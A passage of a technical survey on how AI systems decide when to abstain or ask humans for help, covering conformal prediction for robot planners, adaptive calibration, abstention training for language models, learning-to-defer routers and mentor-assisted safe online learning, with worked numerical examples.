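The plans met their targets, but the robots asked for a lot of help. In food sorting, the robot asked at least once in 46 of the 50 trials. Since 12 plans failed and only 4 trials had no question, at least 8 failures happened in trials where the robot had already consulted a human.

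The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action. It assumes that the robot can carry out the action, that the text describes the scene correctly, and that the human gives faithful help. The rule does not compare the human's accuracy with the robot's before handing over a decision.

Calibration reduced how often the robot needed help. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a fixed level. In the kitchen, the robot needed help on 81% of steps with that rule, compared with 67% with KnowNo, to produce the same share of correct plans. Ren and colleagues also replaced KnowNo's planner, Google's PaLM-2L, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The guarantee holds even with a weaker model, so the plans still met the target, but the robot needed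 help on 86% of steps.

### Training the planner to ask less

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) includes the calibration step in the language model's training. It adds a penalty when the prediction set contains both the right action and a wrong one. The penalty is close to zero when the right action is missing, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to remove wrong ones.

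The test used Gemma3-1B, a small language model, which had to move and pick up objects in a simulated grid with six possible actions. Before training, the model was confidently wrong on every test question. Conformal prediction therefore returned all six actions at every step, so the robot always asked. The table compares ordinary training with training that includes the penalty.

| Coverage target | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, penalty | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, penalty |
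|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Most of the benefit disappears at the strictest target. Each mission has many steps, so half the missions need a human at some point even when the system asks about only 9.7% of steps.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes excessive asking to poor scores. In its system, a model first lists what the person might have meant, such as the left or the right hole for a block, and assigns each possibility a probability. The paper reports that this reduced the model's overconfidence and the number of questions without losing coverage.

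### From correct plans to completed tasks

Some newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models don't write out a plan, so a conformal set can't be used to cover the correct one. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead runs complete tasks with different thresholds for asking an expert, and calibrates on whether the task succeeded. The failures it counts therefore include those of grasping and movement, which KnowNo's guarantee did not cover.

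*VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the robot's chance of success during the task and briefly hands control to an expert program when the estimate is low. In a test of 300 runs across ten simulated tasks, the runs that received help were chosen by ranking them on their complete recordings. A robot in the middle of a task doesn't have a complete recording, so the paper describes the test as a retrospective analysis.

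*ENCP* (2026) measures how an agent's success depends on the amount of help it receives. The agent follows spoken-style directions through a simulated building and asks for help when its conformal set contains more than a chosen number of actions.

| Agent asks when the set has | Share of steps with a question | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
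| more than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The last 36-percentage-point increase in the rate of asking raises the success rate by less than 8 points. The simulator gave the correct action whenever the agent asked, so success rates would be lower with a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

The same paper shows that coverage can fall below its target when calibration ignores the structure of a task. Ordinary conformal prediction, applied to single steps, covered 85.4% of them against a target of 90%, and 60.8% against a target of 70%. The paper's method, which accounts for the whole route, exceeded both targets, with coverage of 96.5% and 89.7%. But its prediction sets were larger, averaging 6.7 actions instead of 2.6 at the 90% target.

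The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that KnowNo's guarantee holds on average and assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Coverage sometimes stays high even when conditions change. When Wang and colleagues moved their planner to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars but kept the old cut-off, coverage was still 98.1% over 80 missions. No theorem guaranteed this result, and a larger change could have led to a different one.

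### Adjusting the cut-off as the data change

If a city becomes foggy after calibration, the score of a new image is more likely to rank near the top, so the probability of passing the cut-off is no longer 90/100. An engineer can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This works only if the relation between images and labels stays the same and the engineer knows how much more common each kind of image has become.

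Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use feedback instead. They let the error allowance change after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the allowance used in round t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ was 0.005 in the experiments. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes balance one miss. A lower allowance raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

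The proof has two parts. First, the allowance can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the allowance rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the allowance falls. Second, the total change in the allowance after T rounds is γ × (αT − number of misses). Since the total change is limited, the number of misses must stay close to αT. For a starting allowance α₁, the observed error rate differs from α by at most

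(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a target and starting allowance of 10%, this bound is 181/T, so the error rate is guaranteed to be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within about 1.8 points after 10,000.

The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. But it guarantees coverage only on average over the stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A system that returned all the labels nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would satisfy this guarantee. Misses can also come in a burst when conditions change. If the allowance starts at 10%, the system returns every label only after 23 misses in a row.

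Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed allowance failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They chose the four stocks they present because the fixed allowance clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12 they examined.

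This update is harder to use in a feedback loop than in a stock market because it needs the right answer after every round. In the market, that answer is available the next day, but a car has to ask for it, so a human would have to label every image. The first part of the proof also fails if an image can belong to a novel class, because even a set of all 43 labels can then omit the correct one. Adding a "none of these" label would fix that.

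### Limiting missed novelties

The loop by Vishwakarma and colleagues, which uses spot checks to limit missed novelties, needs far fewer labels. Its proof assumes stable data, but the correct threshold changes only if the kind of novelty changes. If novel signs become rarer, or ordinary signs start to look different, the share of missed novelties at a given threshold stays the same.

In their experiments, the researchers replaced the constants in the proved safety margin with smaller ones chosen by simulating coin tosses, and they allowed a 20% chance of failure. With these settings and a 5% limit on missed novelties, the loop accepted its first input without a human after about 1,770 inputs when one in five was novel, and after about 14,167 when one in forty was. In both cases, the human had identified about 354 novel inputs by then. The proved margin, at a 5% chance of failure, would require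 roughly 19,000. The smaller constants and looser failure allowance kept misses below the limit in the tests with stable data, but the theorem does not cover this version.

To handle new kinds of novelty, the loop estimates the share of misses from only the most recent novel inputs. An estimate that exceeds the limit by more than the margin indicates that the novelties have changed, and the loop can then discard its data and send everything to the human again. With a window of 5,000 novel inputs, the loop detected a change sooner than with 10,000, but the margin was wider, so it asked more questions. The share of misses can exceed the limit until the loop detects the change, and a proof for changing data is left to future work.

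The three methods limit different errors and require different things from the human:

| Method | What it limits | Labels needed in use | Guarantee when data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Share of cases whose set lacks the right answer | None, after calibration | None |
| Gibbs and Candès | The same share, averaged over a long stream | Every case | Yes, but only for the long-run average |
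| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Share of novel inputs accepted as familiar | All flagged inputs and a random share of the rest | Only if the kind of novelty stays the same |

None of the three improves the network. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) point out in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* that the loop by Vishwakarma and colleagues uses feedback to move a threshold but leaves the network's internal representation unchanged.

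### Language models trained to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a language model to abstain in its own words. In an early example, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, 2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in a large trivia set ten times. If all ten answers were right, they counted the question as known. Otherwise, they trained the model to reply that it didn't know the answer.

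After training, the model either answered correctly or refused appropriately on up to 78.96% of test questions. That figure depends on a strict definition, which counts a refusal as a success even if the model would get the question right nine times out of ten. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model refuse too many questions it could answer, but training it on pairs of better and worse replies reduced this problem.

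A common explanation for why models rarely abstain is that the usual tests reward guessing, an argument that *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) attributes to a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If the test instead deducts three points for a wrong answer, the expected score for an answer that is right with probability p is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%. This change removes the reward for guessing, but a model that overestimates p will still give wrong answers.

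*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* trains a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, giving each training question more weight the more often the model answered it correctly. To measure this, the model answers each question five times, and another language model judges the answers. If all five are wrong, the training example has an "I don't know" marker after its answer. The trained model can then add this marker to its own answers as a warning.

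On general questions, 92.1% of the answers with a marker were wrong. The model put the marker on 11.4% of its right answers, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning, an earlier training method. These figures don't include wrong answers without a marker, but their number can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. The table gives approximate numbers per 100 questions.

| Questions | Right, no marker | Right, marker | Wrong, marker | Wrong, no marker |
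|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (HaluEval) | 26 | 3 | 40 | 31 |
| Medical (MedQA) | 15 | 4 | 41 | 40 |
| Science (SciQ) | 60 | 2 | 8 | 29 |

Of the answers without a marker, 54% were wrong on general questions, 73% on medical ones and 32% on science ones. A doctor who trusted every unmarked answer would be misled by most of them, even though the markers were highly reliable. A 3-billion-parameter model contains little medical knowledge, and a larger one would presumably do better. But the training method sets no limit on unmarked errors, whatever the model's size.

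### Adding a guarantee to a language model's abstention

KnowNo and its successors show that a language model's abstentions can come with a guarantee if the model chooses from a list. Free text has no complete list of possible answers, but an engineer can still use the rank argument to set a threshold for abstaining, given a measure of the model's confidence, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

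Suppose the model answers 99 calibration questions. Each wrong answer gets a score equal to the model's confidence in it, and each right answer gets a score of zero. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the model answers a new question only if its confidence is above that threshold. It therefore answers a new question wrongly only if that answer's score is among the 10 highest of all 100 scores, including its own, and the probability of this is at most 10%.

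If the model got 70 of the 99 questions wrong, the threshold would have to block 61 of those answers. It would also block every right answer given with no more confidence than the most confident of those 61. The model might then answer hardly any questions if its confidence is a poor predictor of whether it is right.

Exchangeability is also harder to defend for a chat assistant than for a robot in one kitchen, because people ask about new events and may change their questions once they learn what the assistant can do. The labels may also be unreliable. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the judging model's labels matched those of a single human annotator on about 93% of 500 answers. If an engineer calibrates with such a judge, the 10% limit covers only the answers that the judge labels wrong, and any errors it labels correct add to the total.

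## Learning when the human should decide

Under Chow's rule, a system decides whether to abstain by weighing the loss from a wrong answer against the loss from abstaining. The rule does not factor in the human's accuracy, so the system can send a case to someone who is more likely than the model to get it wrong. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate the human's chance of being right.

### Chow's rule

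Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters on cheques and other documents. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule in its modern form. A right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs c, which is between 0 and 0.5. If the best label is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore abstain when

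p ≤ 1 − c.

Suppose a mislabelled sign causes €100 of damage on average and a human check costs €5. Then c is 0.05, and the system should answer only if its confidence is above 95%. The test that deducts three points for a wrong answer uses the same rule with c = 0.25, which gives its threshold of 75%.

The rule minimises the average loss only if p is the true probability, and a network's confidence often differs from the true probability. Suppose c is 0.2 and the network reports 90% confidence for a group of images but labels only 70% of them correctly. It will answer, with an average loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have given a loss of 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

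Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating p exactly. With c = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether p is above 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. They train one yes-or-no classifier per label to test this, and the system abstains if every classifier returns "no".

### Comparing the model with the human

A fixed penalty for abstaining would be reasonable if the human were equally reliable on every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary abstention under that assumption. The assumption fails in the paper's example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is poor at recognising unpigmented melanoma, but the doctor may be even worse, in which case the model should decide even though it is unsure.

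Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if asking is free, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the rule with a cost of asking c. The system defers when

human's chance of being right − c ≥ model's chance of being right.

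The cost is again a fraction of the cost of an error.

| Model's chance | Human's chance | Cost of asking | Human's chance less cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Keep |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Keep |

Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.15 would abstain in all three cases, because the model is never more than 85% sure. When the model has a 0.60 chance of being right and the human has a 0.50 chance, handing over 1,000 such cases would add about 100 errors. The decision to defer should therefore not depend on the model's uncertainty alone. A rule that uses only uncertainty can also fail to defer when it should, since a model that is 95% sure should still defer to a human who is right 99% of the time if asking is free.

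The same comparison works with several people. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) gives each expert a separate query cost and chooses the model or expert with the lowest expected total of error and query cost. Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right, a technician has 0.88 at a cost of 0.05, and a specialist has 0.97 at a cost of 0.20. Subtracting the costs leaves 0.83 for the technician and 0.77 for the specialist, so the case goes to the technician.

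### Why training needs a substitute loss

The router, which many papers call a rejector, chooses between the model and the human. Each training example must contain an input, the right label and the human's answer. The deferral loss of an example is 1 if the chosen answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus a penalty for asking if the router deferred to the human.

Neural-network training cannot minimise this loss directly, because it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose an image shows a stop sign, and the system's scores are 2.0 for "stop", 2.3 for "no entry" and 1.1 for "defer". The loss is 1. Raising the score for "stop" by 0.01 brings the system closer to the right answer, but "no entry" still has the highest score, so the loss is still 1. The loss changes only when a different score becomes the highest, so it almost never indicates which way to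 adjust the weights.

Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function whose lowest point should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of labels and use softmax to turn all the scores into shares that add up to 1. Their loss for one example is

−log(share of the right label) − log(share of "defer"),

where the part for "defer" counts only if the human was right. If the human was wrong, training raises only the right label's share. If the human was right, it pushes up both shares, and the balance over many similar examples decides which is larger.

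If the best label is right with probability a and the human with probability b, the loss is lowest when the system gives the best label a share of a/(1 + b) and "defer" a share of b/(1 + b). When a is 0.80 and b is 0.90, the shares are 0.42 and 0.47, so the system defers. When a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, they are 0.40 and 0.33, so the system decides the case itself. Both decisions match the table. A more general version of the loss can include a penalty for asking the human.

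### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, which means that a system that minimises the surrogate over all possible functions and the complete distribution of the data also minimises the deferral loss. A real network can represent only some functions, and its developers have only a finite sample. Consistency therefore shows that training has the right target, but it does not limit the error rate of any system that developers train.

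*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) uses two properties that account for the limits of a real network. A surrogate has realizable consistency if, whenever some system in the network's hypothesis class makes no errors, minimising the surrogate within that class also leads to a system with no errors. A consistency bound applies before training has reached the minimum. It limits how far the deferral loss can be from the best in the class, given how far the surrogate is from its own best value, with a correction for what the class cannot represent.

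Later work showed that the 2020 surrogate is not realizable-consistent. One likely reason is that it penalises even perfect decisions. When the human is right, deferring and giving the right label are both correct, but the system cannot assign both a probability of 1. The penalty in these cases is therefore at least 1.39, however good the system is.

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) solved this problem for a single expert, and Mao and colleagues extended the solution to several. If the only costs are errors, the simplest of their surrogates reduces to

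1 − (combined share of all options that would give the right answer).

Suppose the right label has a share of 0.5, an expert who is right has 0.3, and the wrong options have the remaining 0.2. The penalty is then 0.2. It would be zero if the shares of the right label and that expert added up to 1, however they were divided.

Mao and colleagues prove that this surrogate has both properties for linear models and many kinds of neural network. Their realizability theorem for several experts excludes the logarithm that Mozannar and Sontag used. Without the logarithm, the loss is nearly flat when the right options have a tiny share. If that share is 1%, the correction is about a hundred times weaker than with the logarithm, so training may be slow to fix a confident mistake.

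The new surrogates also cover routers that developers add to a finished model. Earlier surrogates for such routers were realizable-consistent only if each expert's cost was constant, which excludes the usual case where the cost depends on whether the expert is right. The new ones allow such costs with two deciders, such as one model and one human, and with more deciders under further assumptions.

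Almost every real pairing of a model and a human makes some errors, so the realizable guarantee is mainly useful for ruling out a badly designed training target. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, still lists as an open problem that training with a consistent surrogate can produce a system that isn't the best available.

### Training the model and the router together

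Developers can train the model and the router together, or train the model first and add the router afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag describe a situation in which only the first approach works well. The data contain two groups, the classifier can separate labels only with a straight line, and the human labels the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and may fail to separate the labels in either. If the classifier and router are trained together, the router can send the larger group to the human, and the classifier can place its line to separate the labels in the smaller group.

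In tests on 200 randomly generated problems with 1,000 training examples each, joint training produced on average 6.39 percentage points more correct decisions than a router that compared separately estimated confidences for the model and the human. But this gain required a variant of the loss that ignores the correct label whenever the human was right, and the consistent version of the loss only matched the router.

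The successful variant is not consistent. Suppose the model has a 0.60 chance of being right and the human has a 0.50 chance, and the human's errors don't depend on which label is right. The variant then weights the best label by 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and "defer" by 0.50, so it gives the human a case that the model should keep. Consistency alone was therefore a poor guide to which loss would work best with a limited classifier.

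Joint training also needs less data because it trains one network instead of two. In a test on CIFAR-10, a simulated human labelled five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others, for an overall accuracy of 55%. With only 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right on 70.12% of test images, compared with 62.33% for the system with a separate router. With the full training set, its advantage averaged about one percentage point across simulated humans of different abilities.

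A more realistic test used CIFAR10H, which contains about fifty people's labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The researchers simulated an average person by drawing one of those labels at random. They had this person's answers for 5,000 images, plus 50,000 training images with correct labels but no human answers. In one version of joint training, they filled in the missing human answers by predicting which of the 50,000 images the person would have got wrong. In the other, they trained the system on the 50,000 images and then used the 5,000 to teach it when to defer. The table converts their results to numbers per 1,000 images.

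| System | Images sent to the human | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1,000 | 48 |
| Separate router | 205 | 49 |
| Joint training in two steps | 392 | 40 |
| Joint training with gaps filled in | 483 | 37 |

The system with a separate router was about as accurate as the human alone and left the human a fifth of the work. The most accurate system made 12 fewer errors than this one but needed 278 more human answers, or about 23 for each error avoided. It is the better choice only if asking the human a question is less than about 4% as bad as making an error. The experiment did not penalize questions, so it doesn't show how the methods compare at the same workload.

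The two approaches performed almost equally well at detecting hate speech and offensive language in a collection of 24,783 tweets. With a simulated human who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.91% and the separate router 92.42%.

The same experiment shows that adding a fair human can make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for one of the simulated humans, but 44.9 points when a separate router combined the two. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap, so developers have to test the combined system for fairness even if they have tested its parts.

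One reason to add the router later, Montreuil and colleagues point out, is that retraining a large model may cost too much, or be impossible if its owner does not release it. A separately trained model can also take over when the human is unavailable, whereas a jointly trained one may do poorly on the cases it normally hands over, because it was trained to leave them to someone else. But Soen and colleagues note that a simple router that uses only the model's confidence can fail when the experts are specialists or conditions change.

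### Scarce records of human decisions

Learning to defer requires a correct label that doesn't come from the human. If developers treat the human's answer as correct by definition, as active monitoring does, the human's estimated accuracy is always 100%, and the router can't usefully compare the human with the model. A later biopsy might provide the correct label for a skin lesion, but for many other decisions the correct label is never known.

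The records also have to cover the human's mistakes. A person who is right 95.22% of the time makes only about 240 errors in 5,000 answers, and the router must learn the person's weaknesses from those errors. By a rough calculation, if a person gets 90 of 100 cases of one kind right, the margin of error on their accuracy for that kind is still about 6 percentage points either way. Collecting 100 answers for each of the 43 German traffic signs would take 4,300 decisions from one person.

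Researchers have therefore relied heavily on simulated people. *FiFAR* (2023) presents a fraud-detection dataset with 50 simulated analysts because suitable public data may not exist. Madras and colleagues also simulated their decision-makers, in one test using a program to play a judge who predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The program had a 24% error rate, compared with 29% for the basic model, but it was also given whether the defendant had violently reoffended, which is part of the answer and which a real judge could not know in advance.

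In another test, they reversed 30% of the simulated judge's decisions about younger defendants, which would raise a 24% error rate in that group to about 40%. The judge was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either. The learned router sent the judge more cases involving older defendants, where the judge was reliable, and fewer involving younger ones. This is good evidence that the method can find a simple weakness in a decision-maker. Real people's weaknesses are probably harder to find, since they don't usually depend on a single feature such as age.

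Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's decisions, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling would help when data is scarce, but a router trained on the pooled decisions can't distinguish a novice from a specialist.

### Changes in human skill and workload

Pearson (2024) points out in a master's thesis, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, that human experts' decisions change as they gain experience and information. Suppose that, according to the records, the human has a 0.90 chance of being right on some kind of case and the model has a 0.80 chance. If the human's accuracy then falls to 0.75 through fatigue or over-reliance on the model, the router will keep deferring to the human, who will make 50 more errors per 1,000 cases than the model would. It is harder to notice when a novice becomes an expert on cases that the router always gives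 to the model, because the human makes no new decisions on them. Spot checks on those cases could reveal the improvement.

Most routers also assess each case separately and ignore how much work a person can do. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) lists limited human capacity among the problems that learning to defer had not addressed. If a router selects 483 cases but the human has time for 200, developers can raise the penalty for asking until only the 200 cases where the human has the largest advantage remain. The problem is harder when there are several people with separate limits, and Pearson uses an optimisation program to assign all the cases together.

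### Attacks on the router

An attacker can try to change who decides a case without changing what the model would predict. Montreuil warns that manipulated inputs could send cases to weaker decision-makers, raise costs or overload the human experts. For example, a fraudster might adjust the details of a transaction until the router sends it to an analyst who often misses that type of fraud. The analyst may have no reason to suspect that it was misrouted.

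Montreuil reports a framework for attacking and defending routers, with a proof that the defended system recovers the best routing policy when inputs have been manipulated. This kind of proof doesn't cover someone who submits thousands of real borderline cases without altering them, so a system that depends on human experts also needs protection against a flood of requests.

### Switching policy on unfamiliar cases

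A router is also learned, so its estimates can fail under distribution shift. Suppose that on past images resembling a no-entry sign, the model was right 98% of the time and the human 95%. The router will send such images to the model. The model can't label the new delivery-robot sign correctly, but if that sign looks similar, the router will send it to the model too, because the router's estimates come from old data.

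Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in a journal article with the same title as the thesis, argue that a system should switch between deferral policies according to its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data. A blurred image creates a different kind of uncertainty, which more training examples might not reduce.

In the switch described in the thesis, a conformal method first checks whether a case lies in a region where training data were common. If so, the router compares the model with the human as usual. If not, the case goes straight to a human, because the router's estimates are unreliable there. A second method lowers the model's confidence in regions with little data and then uses the ordinary comparison.

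Pearson and colleagues report that both of their methods outperformed the best existing ones in fraud detection. Experiments in the thesis tested its versions with simulated experts and added noise to some of the data to represent changed conditions. Real fraudsters deliberately adapt to the detector, which is a harder test than noise.

The switch uses uncertainty as a trigger again, but only where there is no good estimate of how well either decision-maker would perform. It relies on people handling unfamiliar cases better than the model does. That is plausible for a road sign with a picture of a robot on it, which a driver can probably interpret at first sight, but less certain for a new type of fraud designed to look normal to an analyst.

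### Deferral without learning

In learning to defer, the system learns from recorded decisions beforehand, not from the cases it defers. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates systems that assign each case to a human or a machine from systems in which the two interact and adapt to each other.

If a router sends a person every sign a delivery robot encounters, and the person labels each one correctly, all the decisions are right, but the model and the router don't change. The thousandth sign takes as much of the person's time as the first. To reduce that work, developers have to add a step that updates the model or the router.

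## Asking for help before an act that cannot be undone

A system that acts in the world has to ask for help before an irreversible act, because a mistake could prevent it from continuing. A delivery robot that drives off a quay may never make another delivery, whereas a router that gives a case to the wrong decider makes one error that doesn't affect the next case. Most learning theory provides no rule for asking before an irreversible act.

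### Learning by trial and error

Researchers usually use regret to judge a learner that takes actions. Regret is the reward the learner lost compared with a reference policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The standard guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

A learner can do a great deal of damage even as its error rate falls. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, so by the usual standard it is learning well. But if each mistake has a 10% chance of wrecking the machine, its chance of surviving the first 100 mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

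Small risks also compound. A machine with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step safely has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance of getting through all 1,000, the risk per step can be at most about 1 in 100,000. Limits on the share of failed tasks, such as KnowNo's, have the same weakness. At 99% success per task, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is again 37%.

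*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which learning by trial and error cannot work. An agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a state with no exit where the reward is always 0. The agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, it will do badly in one of the two possible worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret in both.

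Theorists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that traps don't exist or that the agent returns to the start after each episode, which undoes any damage. Others define regret so that earlier disasters no longer count. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such settings explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Adding a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can consult a human authority called a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or queries the mentor. If it queries, it learns what the mentor would do and does that.

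Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The agent never observes this number, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. The product of all the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run, and regret is the difference between two such products:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds) − (agent's chance).

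If the mentor would get through the run with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, even in the worst case, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also goes to zero. The total risk must vanish, not just the average per round. Risk already taken during a run still counts, but the agent knows T in advance and is more careful in longer runs.

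The agent also needs some way to apply one answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's answer from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. The agent doesn't need to know L.

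### Why a few questions may not be enough

The first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose query rate goes to zero, there are cases in which the expected regret approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. In those cases, the agent is almost certain to cause one.

Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent may ask for help 1,000 times in a million rounds. An adversary divides the interval into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions carries no risk there. The other action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Local generalization holds because the risk changes gradually.

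An answer in one section provides no information about any other, so at least 9,000 sections remain unknown. The agent can only guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds safely is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs the number of sections to grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T. With one section per round, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least about 61%. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

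### The algorithm and its guarantee

The adversary has freedom in this example because the mentor's policy can differ in every section. The positive theorem requires the policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also limits Rejectron's errors, and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the theorem requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case when the true rule is in the class.

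The algorithm first replaces the class with a finite list of representative policies, each with the same weight. Each round then works as follows:

1. With a small probability, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. This is a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm.
2. The agent chooses a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action it proposes.
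3. It looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action. If there is none within a set distance, it queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The theorem follows because step 1 limits how many mistakes the agent makes and step 3 limits how dangerous each one can be. With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L equal to 1, the distance is 0.0001. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the agent acts differently from the mentor about 100 times, and each time the additional risk is at most 0.0001, so the total additional risk is at most about 1%. The agent sends about 100,000 queries, mostly in step 1.

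Step 3 also produces a limited number of queries. If the mentor confirms the proposed action, the new input is far from every stored input with that action, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. If the mentor chooses a different action, the proposal was a mistake, and step 1 already limits such mistakes.

For n-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds with a query shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

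The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so the agent is only as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.999 chance of acting safely at each step has only a 0.37 chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and the agent's chance may be just as low. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to give up an application if no mentor is almost always safe.

Local generalization may also fail. If a network represents the delivery-robot sign almost exactly like "no entry" but the safe action is different, the nearest stored answer is close but wrong, so the agent doesn't ask for help. The theorem requires only that the assumption hold for some distance measure, but the agent must compute the distance to the nearest stored answer correctly, which real monitors can't yet do reliably.

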